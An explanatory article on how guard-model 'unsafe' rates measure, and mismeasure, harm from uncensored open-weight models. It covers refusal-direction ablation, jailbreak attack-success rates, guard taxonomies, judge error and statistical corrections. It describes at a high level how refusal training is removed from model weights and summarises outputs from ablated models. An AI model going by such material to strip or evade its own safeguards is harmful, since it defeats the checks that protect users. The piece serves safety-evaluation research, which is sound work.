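# Guard-model verdicts as a measure of harm from uncensored open-weight models

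## Uncensored models, guard models and the guard-unsafe rate

An open-weight language model is one that anyone can download, run and change, because its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, are public. Well-known families include Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. Before release, developers normally put such a model through refusal training, which means training it further on dangerous or objectionable requests until it declines most of them. What the model learns is stored in the parameters, so anyone who has them can edit them or retrain the model until most of the refusals stop. The result is called an uncensored model. Researchers use one such change, refusal-direction ablation, as a test condition. It edits a model's internals to suppress refusals.

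Studies of uncensored models often summarize their results as one number, the guard-unsafe rate. Researchers send the model a set of harmful requests, pass each answer to a guard model (a classifier trained to label a prompt or response safe or unsafe), and report the share of answers that the guard labels unsafe. The rate takes few resources to compute, and anyone with the same files can reproduce it.

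Using the guard-unsafe rate to measure harm requires a further inference. An uncensored model complies more often, meaning it does what the request asks, but its answers may be incorrect or unusable. An answer's harmful consequence is the harm it could plausibly cause if someone used it, which depends on what the answer contains and what a reader could do with it. A guard's label may track compliance or harmful consequence, or neither very well, depending on the guard.

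In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs counted 3,471 original uncensored models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. It also found 8,164 repackaged copies, compressed to run on consumer hardware, or about 2.4 for each original. These are counts of repositories, and two repositories can hold the same parameters. GPT-5 sorted the 17,727 candidates in a single pass, and nobody checked its labels against human ones, so the order of magnitude is more reliable than the exact counts.

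### How a guard model produces a label

Most guards are language models. Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B, for example, is a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned to classify content. To check a model's answer, software gives the guard a single text containing an instruction to check the last message for unsafe content, a list of hazard categories, the user's request and the model's answer, in that order. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the request must be included whenever the guard classifies an answer, because it provides the context.

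The guard then continues that text, as any language model would. The first line of its output is "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", a second line lists the codes of the violated categories, for instance S2 for non-violent crimes. A researcher can use this label directly. The documentation in Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* also describes using the probability of the first token (a word or piece of a word) as a score for "unsafe" and choosing a threshold. Lowering the threshold can only add unsafe labels to the same set of answers.

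A guard model's verdict depends on its list of hazards. Llama Guard 3 uses thirteen categories from a taxonomy by MLCommons, an industry consortium, and the 8B version adds a fourteenth for the abuse of code interpreters. Meta defines the categories by the content of a response. The entry for non-violent crimes covers responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse" such crimes, including arson. Both a sentence praising arson and a workable plan for it fit that wording. The definition does not take into account whether instructions work, how easily the reader could have found them elsewhere or how bad the result would be. Another category covers specialised financial, medical or legal advice, so a correct and helpful answer about a tax return can also be labelled unsafe.

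Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) state in *SAFETYANALYST* that current moderation systems learn a direct relationship between content and harmfulness, with no explicit account of what the content would cause. Their system instead builds a tree of possible consequences for each request. A language model lists the people a helpful answer might affect, the actions that might follow and the effects of each action, and rates every effect for likelihood, severity and immediacy. A formula with 28 adjustable weights then adds these up into one harmfulness score. This score is much closer to a measure of harmful consequences than a hazard list is. But the released system only estimates what would follow from a request if a model complied. It does not examine a model's actual answer, which may be wrong or useless.

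### What separates one guard from another

A "judge" is any automatic evaluator of responses, whether a guard model, a general language model with a grading prompt, or a plain list of phrases. Six classifiers that can serve as judges detect rather different things.

| Judge | What the label decides | Text it receives | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Whether the last message contains content on the hazard list | Request and answer | Safe or unsafe, with category codes |
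| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | The same, with fourteen hazards | Request and answer, with any images | Safe or unsafe, with category codes |
| WildGuard (Ai2) | Whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, whether the answer is a refusal | Request and answer | Three separate labels |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | How safe the content is, and whether an answer is a refusal | Request, or request and answer | Safe, controversial or unsafe; category; refusal label |
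| ShieldGemma (Google) | Whether a text breaks a stated policy | The policy, with the request or with request and answer | Yes or no, with a probability |
| HarmBench classifier | Whether the answer carries out the harmful behaviour | A description of the behaviour, and the answer | Yes or no |

Llama Guard 4 differs from its predecessor mainly in scope, and its label has the same meaning. The model has 12 billion parameters, and Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* describes training it on text and multiple images together.

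Han, Rao and colleagues (2024) trained WildGuard to do three jobs, one of which is to label refusals. *The Ai2 Safety Toolkit*, from their institute, explains that a harm label alone is not enough, because the answer to an innocent request is harmless whether the model helps or needlessly refuses. The same limitation matters for uncensored models, since a fall in refusals and a rise in harmful content are separate changes and a single label records only one of them.

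Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", so a researcher has to decide whether those answers count as unsafe before reporting a rate. NVIDIA's safety dataset, Aegis, has a similarly ambiguous category called "Needs Caution". *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (Zheng, Rana and Stolcke, 2024) describes how NVIDIA trained one version of Llama Guard to treat that category as safe and another to treat it as unsafe. Guard models also differ in which categories they list as unsafe. The list in NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* includes profanity, which Meta's does not.

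Some judges receive less text. Zheng and colleagues describe OpenAI's moderation service as taking a text and returning a probability for each unsafe category. If a researcher submits only the answer, "Yes, you can mix them" gets the same score whether the question was about paint or cleaning products.

Three terms describe how often guards make mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that a judge flags. Specificity is the share of harmless responses that it passes. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are harmful. On Meta's internal test of English responses, Llama Guard 3 had a sensitivity of 93.1%, a specificity of 96.0% and a precision of 94.7%. Those are good figures, but "harmful" there means harmful under Meta's own policy, and Meta cautions that a guard should do better on test data whose policy matches the guard's.

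The Aegis results show how much the match can matter. Zheng and colleagues list an F1 score of 0.62 for Meta's original Llama Guard on the Aegis test set (F1 combines precision and sensitivity, and 1 is perfect). NVIDIA's two retrained versions scored 0.76 and 0.85. The first treated "Needs Caution" as safe, and the second treated it as unsafe, as the test did. Yet the three guards were nearly level, at 0.930, 0.941 and 0.941, on a measure that averages over all possible thresholds. So the original guard ranked texts from safe to unsafe about as well as the others, and most of the gap in F1 seems to come from where each guard set the boundary between safe and unsafe.

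A vendor's error figures therefore do not carry over to a new study. What a study can do is draw a calibration sample, a subset of its own answers that people label, and estimate the guard's errors from that. Researchers often sum up the match between guard and people with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. The correction for chance is large when nearly all answers get the same label. If a guard and a person each call 90% of answers unsafe, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44.

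Even a kappa of 1 would not establish construct validity, which is how well a measurement captures the concept it is said to measure. If the human labellers worked from the guard's hazard list, perfect agreement would show that the guard applies the list correctly, but not that the list identifies the answers that could hurt someone.

### The rate and its neighbours

Suppose a researcher puts $n$ requests $x_1, \dots, x_n$ to a model and gets the answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$. With a guard $G$,

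$$\text{guard-unsafe rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[G(x_i, y_i) = \text{unsafe}\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. Sixty-two unsafe labels on 100 answers make a rate of 62%. Nothing in the formula weighs one answer against another. A crude insult and a workable attack plan add the same amount.

Some evaluators publish the complement of the guard-unsafe rate, which is the fraction of answers that a judge marks safe. *LLaMA Guard 3*, a test description from the Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI), interprets this score as the model's ability to "identify and mitigate unsafe behavior". The score alone doesn't establish that ability, because a model too weak to write a coherent answer could also score well.

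The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. Researchers often measure it with a phrase list. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026), for example, counts a response as a refusal if it contains at least one phrase from the list. Subtracting the refusal rate from 100% does not give the rate of harmful responses, because the remainder also includes harmless answers. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, divides its non-harmful rate into refusals and safe answers. GPT-5 had a higher non-harmful rate than Gemini 2.5 on every task, and most of GPT-5's non-harmful results were refusals. For a model like that, the other results are weak evidence of how it would respond if it stopped refusing.

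The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful, but the term doesn't specify the judge. In many studies, ASR is the guard-unsafe rate. *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (2025) calculates one version of ASR without a guard, using a list of refusal strings. The list includes "Sorry" and "As an", so a fully compliant answer that opens with "As an example" contains a refusal string. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) uses a prompted language model as the judge. It gives a 1 only if the response directly resolves the request and offers the user substantial assistance, and it is instructed to ignore disclaimers. This measures compliance, with some regard for usefulness, and doesn't require a hazard list.

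### One headline, four answers

In a hypothetical example, four models receive a mild request to write a fake news headline saying that the town library will close for good on Friday. One declines, one makes an obvious joke, one writes a headline that a prankster could post, and one produces incoherent text. The table gives hypothetical scores that each kind of judge could return.

| Answer | Phrase list | Guard with a misinformation category | Guard with Llama Guard 3's list | Person judging harm |
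|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't write false news." | Refusal | Safe | Safe | Harmless |
| "Library Shuts After Dragon Eats Cookbooks" | No refusal | Safe or unsafe | Safe | Harmless |
| "Council Confirms Library Will Close for Good on Friday" | No refusal | Unsafe | Safe | Mildly harmful |
| "Library the Friday of closes council the of" | No refusal | Safe or unsafe | Safe or unsafe | Harmless |
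| **Share counted against the model** | **75%** | **25% to 75%** | **0% to 25%** | **25%** |

The phrase list is the easiest to follow. Only the first answer contains "I can't", so the other three count as successes, gibberish included.

Llama Guard 3's list has no general category for misinformation. Its nearest entries are defamation, which concerns a real, living person, and elections, which concerns false information about voting. A guard that applied the list strictly would pass the usable headline. If the request were instead for a headline about the polling station closing on Friday, the elections category would apply, and if it were for one about the arrest of a named mayor, the defamation category would apply. Meta acknowledges that the guard may need factual, up-to-date knowledge to judge both categories, and that its training data may not supply it.

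Guard models can label jokes unsafe. Ollama, which makes a program for running models locally, gives an example on its *llama guard3* page in which a user asks how to adopt a llama and the assistant replies, "Go to the zoo and steal one!" The guard labels the reply unsafe, category S2. Ollama presents the guard as a filter that screens replies before customers see them, and in that use the error is minor because the customer only misses a silly joke. When guard verdicts are used to measure harm, the joke counts as much as any other reply labelled unsafe.

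Guard models can also misclassify incoherent text as unsafe. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examined responses from a Llama model that the researchers had made unstable. Llama Guard often flagged nonsensical responses as unsafe, while the HarmBench classifier, whose prompt filters out irrelevant and benign outputs, assessed more accurately whether the model had complied. The researchers selected these failure cases and did not report how frequently they occur. Altering a model's parameters can damage its fluency, so a guard with this weakness would count some of the resulting incoherent text as unsafe.

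One cell in the bottom row deserves a second look. A guard with Llama Guard 3's list could reach 25%, the same figure as the person, by flagging the gibberish and passing the usable headline. The two rates would match exactly while disagreeing on half of the answers. (Training data can tilt a guard's labels as well, for instance towards certain styles of answer.)

### Why researchers began to report two scores

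Researchers have reported guard scores alongside refusal scores since at least 2024, when Arditi, Obeso and colleagues described refusal-direction ablation in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Arditi and colleagues gave each answer a refusal score of 1 if it contained any of twelve phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and a safety score of 1 if Llama Guard 2, with Meta's default prompt and eleven hazard categories, labelled it safe. They added the safety score because a phrase match does not show whether an answer is coherent or contains anything harmful.

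Their appendix has three instructive cases, all from models with refusals ablated. The altered Llama 3 70B, asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, opened with "I'm happy to help!" and then explained why the Earth is round. An altered Gemma 7B, asked for a bomb tutorial, gave a recipe that the researchers class as not harmful. Neither answer contains a refusal phrase, and Llama Guard 2 labelled both safe. An altered Qwen 72B began with a stock refusal and then outlined what it had declined to provide. The phrase list counted this answer as a refusal, although the guard labelled it unsafe.

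Arditi and colleagues also put error bars on their rates, using the standard error

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

for a rate $p$ on $n$ prompts. With their 100 prompts, a rate of 50% has a standard error of five percentage points. This covers the luck of the draw in a sample of prompts. It leaves out the guard's own mistakes, which would persist with a million prompts.

Another of their results shows why such rates should not be treated as fixed properties of a model. They tested an altered Llama 2 7B on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, under twelve system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). Its ASR averaged 30.0%, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points. An altered Qwen 7B averaged 76.7%, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. Each model's parameters stayed the same throughout, so a rate for the Llama model means little without its system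 prompt.

In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning wears down refusals, a refusal classifier and Llama Guard 3 disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 answers to harmful requests (10.6%). In 92% of those disagreements, the answer matched no refusal pattern but the guard still rated it safe, as with the flat-Earth reply. The study therefore never infers refusal from the absence of an unsafe label. It also adds a coherence check based on how improbable the text is under the original model.

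*INSEP* (2026), which proposes a defence against refusal-direction ablation, splits the verdict further. A prompted language model checks separately whether a reply refuses, whether it is coherent and whether it directly attempts the request, while a different classifier scores harm. The paper also describes a modified version of the phrase list from Arditi and colleagues (2024), with 23 phrases and a search limited to the first 150 characters of a reply. The 2024 rule would count an answer that complies for three paragraphs and apologises in the fourth as a refusal, but the modified version would not.

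## Measurement theory: what the rate could mean and how judge error distorts it

Suppose a study reports that a guard model labelled 73% of an uncensored model's answers unsafe. A reader could take this to mean that the model has mostly stopped refusing, that it mostly does what people ask, that most of its answers contain text on a hazard list, that most of them could hurt someone, or that its release has made the world more dangerous. These are different claims, and some are much harder to check than others.

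| Concept | Question | What a researcher needs to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Absence of refusal | Did the model decline? | The answer |
| Compliance | Did it do what the request asked? | The request and the answer |
| Unsafe text | Does the answer contain material on a stated hazard list? | The list, and a reader who can apply it |
| Harmful consequence | Could someone plausibly do harm with the answer? | Subject knowledge, and sometimes a test of whether the content works |
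| Added risk | How much more harm happens because the model exists? | Data on who asks, what they do with the answers and what they could have found elsewhere |

The flat-Earth reply that Arditi and colleagues recorded neither refused nor complied, so even the top two rows can give different results for the same reply. Judges also belong in different rows, as Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues point out in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026): a phrase list in the first, the HarmBench classifier in the second and Llama Guard 3 in the third. An answer could count as a successful attack under all three and still be useless to a criminal.

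Added risk can't be measured from answers alone, because it also depends on how often people make each kind of request. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) roughly adjusts for this by multiplying the share of requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common that kind of request is in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Models refused sexual requests and requests about violence or extremism at similar rates on benchmarks, but after the adjustment, the figure for sexual content was about ten times higher than the figure for violence or extremism because users ask for it more. People who seek out an uncensored model may well make different requests from WildChat's users, so adjusting for their requests would need new data.

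### Constructs and stand-ins

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought to computing the vocabulary that social scientists have long used for measuring things nobody can observe. A construct is the abstract thing a researcher wants to measure, such as socioeconomic status or a teacher's effectiveness. An operationalisation is the procedure that infers it from something observable, such as income or test scores. The inference always involves assumptions, and Jacobs and Wallach want researchers to state and test them before using the numbers.

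In one of their cases, American hospitals use software to choose patients for extra support. This support is meant for people with the greatest care needs, but many of the models predict care costs instead, because cost data are easier to get. Two equally ill patients can have very different costs if one has worse access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues analysed one such model and found that only 18% of the patients it selected were Black, although Black Americans have worse health on average. Another case is COMPAS, which scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. It defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which misses crimes that lead to no arrest and includes false arrests.

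A guard-unsafe rate has the same structure when a study uses it to measure harm. Harm is the construct, text that matches a hazard list is the stand-in, and the study assumes that the two rise and fall together.

Jacobs and Wallach separate reliability, whether a repeated measurement gives the same result, from validity, whether the result is right. Guard-unsafe rates do well on reliability, since the same guard with the same settings and files should return nearly the same number each time, which some human panels would not. But a judge can be steady because it overlooks differences that matter. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven language-model judges on edited text. Some edits were irrelevant to the verdict, while others changed what was being judged. With thresholds set to make them steady, the judges on average kept their verdict on 94.5% of the irrelevant edits and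 responded to only 31.9% of the real changes. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, responded to 56.1% of the real changes. These were general judges rather than guard models, so the figures don't carry over, but they show that good repeatability doesn't establish validity.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the framework to language-model judges and distinguishes random error, which shrinks as the sample grows, from systematic error, which doesn't. A guard model that labels every joke about arson as a real plan makes a systematic error.

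Jacobs and Wallach treat construct validity as a matter of degree and break it into several aspects. One is content validity, the extent to which the procedure captures the substance of the construct and nothing else. People disagree about what harm is, so a study has to say which understanding it uses. The rate also gives every unsafe answer the same weight, which is a second difficulty for content validity.

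The rate has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same construct. Two guards with similar hazard lists will often agree, but Jacobs and Wallach warn about this kind of evidence. COMPAS scores would probably correlate with those of another tool that relies on arrests, and the correlation would not reveal the flaw they share. The rate has discriminant validity if it doesn't also track things it shouldn't, which for a guard could include an answer's length or tone.

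Predictive validity would be the most informative aspect of validity for uncensored models. A measurement has it if it predicts something relevant outside the measurement procedure. A guard-unsafe rate would qualify if, for example, models with higher rates also gave more answers that a specialist could use.

### When two rates are comparable

Most studies of uncensored models compare an altered model with its original, or one altered model with another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions under which comparing ASRs is meaningful.

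They compare an attack success rate (ASR) to a survival rate in a clinical trial. If 65% of patients on a new drug and 40% on the old one survive for three years, a doctor who calls the new drug better is making a claim about all future patients, and the survival rates are only estimates of the quantities in that claim. An ASR is likewise an estimate of a quantity with three parts: a criterion for success (written $s$), a distribution of harmful requests, and the conditions under which the attacker works. A real study replaces the criterion with a judge $J$ and the distribution with a list of prompts, so the researcher observes only $J$'s verdicts when trying to learn about $s$.

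Their first condition is conceptual coherence, which means that the two underlying quantities must be worth comparing. Two-year survival on one drug and three-year survival on another would fail this condition. Chouldechova and colleagues found the same problem in a well-known attack study, which reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The study counted a request as a success for its own method if the best of 392 responses passed the judge, but it used only one response per request for the rival.

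More attempts raise the rate without any change in the model. If each attempt on a request succeeds with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-q)^K$$

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate that with $q$ at 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 60% in 90 attempts and 98% in 392. Chouldechova and colleagues also tested this on Llama 2 7B Chat, generating 50 responses to each of 160 unmodified harmful requests at a setting that makes output highly random. At least one response passed the judge for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same model and requests with a single response each, though with a different judge. The measured rates for an original model sampled once per request and an uncensored version sampled ten times would therefore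 differ even if the edit had done nothing.

The other condition, measurement validity, requires that the observed rates accurately measure the underlying quantities. The prompts alone can violate it. Those 160 requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten requests in the political activities category, one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. Helping with the acceptable requests harms nobody, but a judge of compliance will count each as a success.

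A precise criterion isn't necessarily a good one, either. Their example is a study that defines undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". A judge could apply that definition perfectly, but the results would have no bearing on safety.

Chouldechova and colleagues exclude attacks that need access to a model's weights, because those need a different setup, so applying their conditions to uncensored models extends their work. The extension seems safe for judge error, since the algebra involves only answers and labels, not how the model came to produce the answers.

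### How judge error moves the rate

Let $p$ be the true share of harmful answers, under whatever definition of harmful the study has chosen. Let $Se$ be the guard's sensitivity and $Sp$ its specificity. An answer can get an unsafe label in two ways. It may be harmful and the guard catches it, which accounts for a share $Se \cdot p$ of all answers. Or it may be harmless and the guard flags it anyway, which accounts for $(1-Sp)(1-p)$. The expected observed rate $r$ is the sum:

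$$r = Se\cdot p + (1-Sp)(1-p)$$

Collecting the terms in $p$ gives a straight line:

$$r = (1-Sp) + (Se+Sp-1)\,p$$

The line starts at $1-Sp$ when no answer is harmful and reaches $Se$ when all of them are. Its slope, $Se+Sp-1$, is Youden's J. The slope is 1 for a perfect guard and 0 for a guard that flags at random, whose flag rate stays the same however many answers are harmful.

Solving for $p$ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

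$$\hat{p} = \frac{r+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation and credits the estimator to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating the prevalence of a disease from the results of an imperfect screening test.

In a hypothetical example, a guard with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 judges an original model whose true rate of harmful answers is 4% and an uncensored version whose true rate is 80%.

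| Share of all answers | Original model | Uncensored model |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 4% | 80% |
| Harmful and flagged | 3.6% | 72% |
| Harmless and flagged | 4.8% | 1% |
| **Observed guard-unsafe rate** | **8.4%** | **73%** |
| Precision | 43% | 99% |

Judge error makes the original model look twice as harmful as it is and the uncensored model less harmful than it is. The true gap of 76 points shrinks to 64.6, which is 76 multiplied by the slope of 0.85. Judge error distorts the ratio more. The uncensored model gives 20 times as many harmful answers as the original, but a paper using the raw rates would report a factor of less than nine.

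Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out where the bias changes direction. The guard overstates the true rate below

$$\frac{1-Sp}{(1-Se)+(1-Sp)}$$

and understates it above. For the invented guard the crossover is one third. Original models normally lie below it and thoroughly uncensored ones above, so equal guard errors tend to make the effect of an edit look smaller.

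The same guard has a precision of 99% on the uncensored model but 43% on the original, because the original gives so few harmful answers that false alarms outnumber them. A study that measures 99% precision on an uncensored model therefore can't use that figure to judge how far to trust the guard's flags on the original.

Real judges can be much worse than this one. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that its chosen ensemble of evaluators passed 16.4% of hazardous responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. The ensemble had the best balance among the candidates, and its designers deliberately accepted more false alarms to keep missed hazards low. In the notation above, $Se$ is 0.836, $Sp$ is 0.621 and the slope is 0.457. If those errors applied to the two models in the table, the observed rates would be about 40% and 74%, and more than half of the gap would disappear.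 A model with no hazardous responses would score 37.9%. The benchmark measures responses to adversarial prompts, often in encoded or otherwise odd formats, which are hard to judge, so plain requests to an uncensored model may produce fewer errors. The benchmark's documentation says that absolute unsafe-response rates are not precise point estimates.

### Where the raw rate is enough

The rate is still useful despite these limits. It is cheap to measure and repeatable, and Wan and colleagues credit automatic evaluators with making large-scale testing possible. Without hiring a panel of experts, a developer can use it to check whether last week's change to a model broke its refusals.

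The raw rate can also establish that a large difference exists. The observed rate was 8.4% for the original model and 73% for the uncensored version. If the two were equally harmless and guard error explained the whole rise, the guard would have to flag about 72% of the uncensored version's harmless answers. Its specificity would have to fall from 95% to 28%, which is hard to believe of a decent guard. The experiments by Wan and colleagues also support this conclusion. All eight of their judges gave refusal-direction ablation a far higher success rate than a prompt-based attack, although the size of the gap varied.

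The argument is good for unsafe text but much weaker for harmful consequence. Suppose 80 of 100 answers from the uncensored model contain text on the hazard list, but only 30 of those 80 would be useful to someone who wanted to do harm. The guard flags 27 of the 30 useful answers, 45 of the 50 useless ones and 1 of the 20 clean ones, 73 in total. Its specificity for unsafe text is 95%. If it is meant to detect harmful consequence, 70 of the answers are harmless and it flags 46 of them, so its specificity is 34% and its precision 37%.

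A guard's sensitivity and specificity depend on the answers it judges and the definition of harm, so they can change with the definition even when the guard and the answers stay the same. A sceptic can accept that the uncensored model produces far more unsafe text and still reasonably question how much more harm anyone could do with it.

### When the guard makes different errors on different models

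The examples so far assumed that the guard has the same error rates for both models. Jacobs and Wallach give an example where errors differ between groups. Men and women both overstate their height on dating websites, but men do so more often and by more, so self-reports exaggerate the average height difference between them.

Take two uncensored models, both truly at 80%, and a guard with a specificity of 0.95 on each. One model writes in a dry, indirect style, and the guard catches only 70% of its harmful answers. The other writes bluntly, and the guard catches 95%. The observed rates are

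$$0.70\times0.80 + 0.05\times0.20 = 0.57$$

$$0.95\times0.80 + 0.05\times0.20 = 0.77$$

A leaderboard would show the dry model as 20 points safer. Correcting both rates with the same average sensitivity (0.90) and specificity (0.95) widens this false gap to 23.5 points, with Rogan–Gladen estimates of 61% and 85%. The gap grows because the formula divides the difference between the observed rates by the slope, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, or 0.85.

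A judge can also distort a comparison when it is equally accurate on both systems. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which two systems both truly succeed half of the time and the judge is right on 80% of each system's outputs. The observed success rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more successes on the first system and raises more false alarms on the second.

They also collect hints that this happens outside constructed examples. One team of attackers noticed that their judges often misclassified a type of safe behavior from Claude 2.1 as harmful, which rarely happened with other models. Another team's classifier flagged responses that contained only an end-of-text marker, until the researchers filtered them out. An altered model that sometimes produces broken output would be exposed to that error, unlike the original.

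*Fool's Gold* (2026), a study of a deceptive defence against the removal of safeguards from open-weight models, includes an audit of its judge. The judge looks for fatal errors in answers rather than unsafe text, but the statistical problem is the same. An expert reviewed a sample of answers without knowing which models they came from. The judge had missed 17 of the 22 fatal errors (77%) that the expert found in answers from undefended models, and 6 of the 39 (15%) in answers from defended ones. This difference makes the defence look more effective than it is. The study's correction assumes equal error in the two groups, but still cuts the measured benefit roughly in half.

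### Working a calibration sample

A researcher who wants the true rate for one model can estimate it from a calibration sample, without knowing the guard's sensitivity or specificity in advance. Suppose a guard flags 73% of 500 outputs, which is 365 of them. People then label 100 outputs drawn at random from the flagged ones and 100 drawn from the unflagged ones, without seeing the guard's verdicts. They find 92 of the flagged outputs harmful and 20 of the unflagged. The estimate weights each finding by the size of its group:

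$$\hat{p} = 0.73\times0.92 + 0.27\times0.20 = 0.726$$

So about 72.6% of the outputs are harmful. Three pieces of luck affect the estimate: which flagged outputs the people happened to label, which unflagged ones, and which 500 outputs the study happened to collect. Their variances add up:

$$\frac{0.73^2\times0.92\times0.08}{100} + \frac{0.27^2\times0.20\times0.80}{100} + \frac{(0.92-0.20)^2\times0.73\times0.27}{500} \approx 0.00071$$

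The square root is 0.027, and 1.96 times that gives a 95% interval of about ±5 points.

The estimate almost equals the raw 73% because the guard's two kinds of error happened to nearly cancel. It wrongly flagged about 5.8% of all outputs and missed harm in 5.4%. For another guard, the same raw rate could be far from the true rate.

Labeling only the flagged outputs covers most of the harm and gives the judge's precision. Multiplying the raw rate by that precision gives 0.73 × 0.92, or 67.2%. This removes the false alarms but leaves out the harm the judge missed, so the estimate is 5.4 points too low. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) corrects ASRs this way, citing the expense of labeling the responses its judge did not flag.

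Reading sensitivity straight off the 200 labels is also a mistake, because they cover 100 of the 135 unflagged outputs but only 100 of the 365 flagged ones, so misses are overrepresented. Weighting the labels to correct for this gives an estimated sensitivity of 93%. Without weights the estimate is 82%, since the guard had flagged 92 of the 112 outputs that people found harmful. Putting the unweighted error rates into the Rogan–Gladen formula would give a harmful rate of 87%, compared with 72.6% from the correctly weighted labels.

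Adding a guard to 200 human labels improves the estimate modestly. Human labels on 200 randomly drawn outputs would give an interval of about ±6 points on their own. The guard narrows that to ±5, which would otherwise take about 280 labels. Lee and colleagues examined seven language-model judges on data where people had chosen the better of two chatbot answers. For all seven, the human labels alone would have given a less variable estimate than the judge's corrected verdicts. On an easier task, a judge's corrected verdicts did give a less variable estimate than the labels alone.

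### Why the labels must come from the model under study

The shares of harmful answers that people find among flagged and unflagged answers depend on how much harm a model produces. For the hypothetical guard with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, 99% of the uncensored model's flagged answers are harmful, and so are 30% of its unflagged ones. Applying those shares to the original model's observed flag rate of 8.4% gives an estimated harm rate of 35%, when the true rate is 4%.

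The Rogan–Gladen estimator avoids that failure. Lee and colleagues show that it stays unbiased when the share of harmful answers changes, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets. Removing refusals makes this assumption doubtful. The original model's harmless answers are mostly refusals, which a guard can usually recognise, while the uncensored model's are more likely to be jokes, bad advice on an alarming subject or fragments of sentences. Specificity measured on refusals would probably be too high for these other answers.

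*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly borrowed error rates can mislead. The task was marking exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. After a Rogan–Gladen correction with one set of error rates for both models, Gemma was 33 points behind, and the confidence interval excluded zero by a wide margin. The judge's slope was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, and dividing by a slope of 0.09 multiplies an error elevenfold.

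Estimating the judge's error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. A method that starts from the human labels and gives less weight to a poor judge recovered the right sign, although it put Gemma's lead at 14.9 points. Even in mathematics, where the judge's errors on the two models looked similar, using the same error rates for both turned a near tie into a clear loss for Gemma. Whether a given guard's errors transfer between models needs to be tested, and the test requires labeled outputs from both.

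Fiedler asks researchers to report each model's sensitivity, specificity and slope with confidence intervals, and to say whether and how they corrected the verdicts. Fiedler also asks them to make a weaker claim when the slope is small or differs between models. A study comparing an uncensored model with its original therefore needs two calibration samples, one for each model. The extra work is a fair objection, but researchers who can't do it can still publish the raw rates and label them as uncorrected.

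### What human labels cannot settle

Human labellers follow a guideline, which determines what their labels measure. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, labellers scored a model's intent and compliance, so malicious code that would never run could still count as harmful. Wan and colleagues counted an answer about weapons or hacking as harmful if it gave steps, even steps that would fail, but counted fake news only if it could plausibly cause harm. Both rules are defensible, but a guard-unsafe rate corrected with either set of labels would still estimate what the guideline describes, which is partly or wholly compliance.

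Nguyen and colleagues point out that disagreement between two judges doesn't by itself show which is wrong, since they may define success differently. The same is true when a guard model and a human labeller disagree. If the guard flags a poison recipe that wouldn't work and the labeller passes it, the guard has made an error only if the study was meant to measure harmful consequences.

Labellers are also limited by what they know. Wan and colleagues note from their own labelling that a programmer who can often tell whether a piece of code would work may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country as plausible. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* adds that trained annotators also find adversarial responses hard to label, and that their disagreements limit how well any judge can score against their labels.

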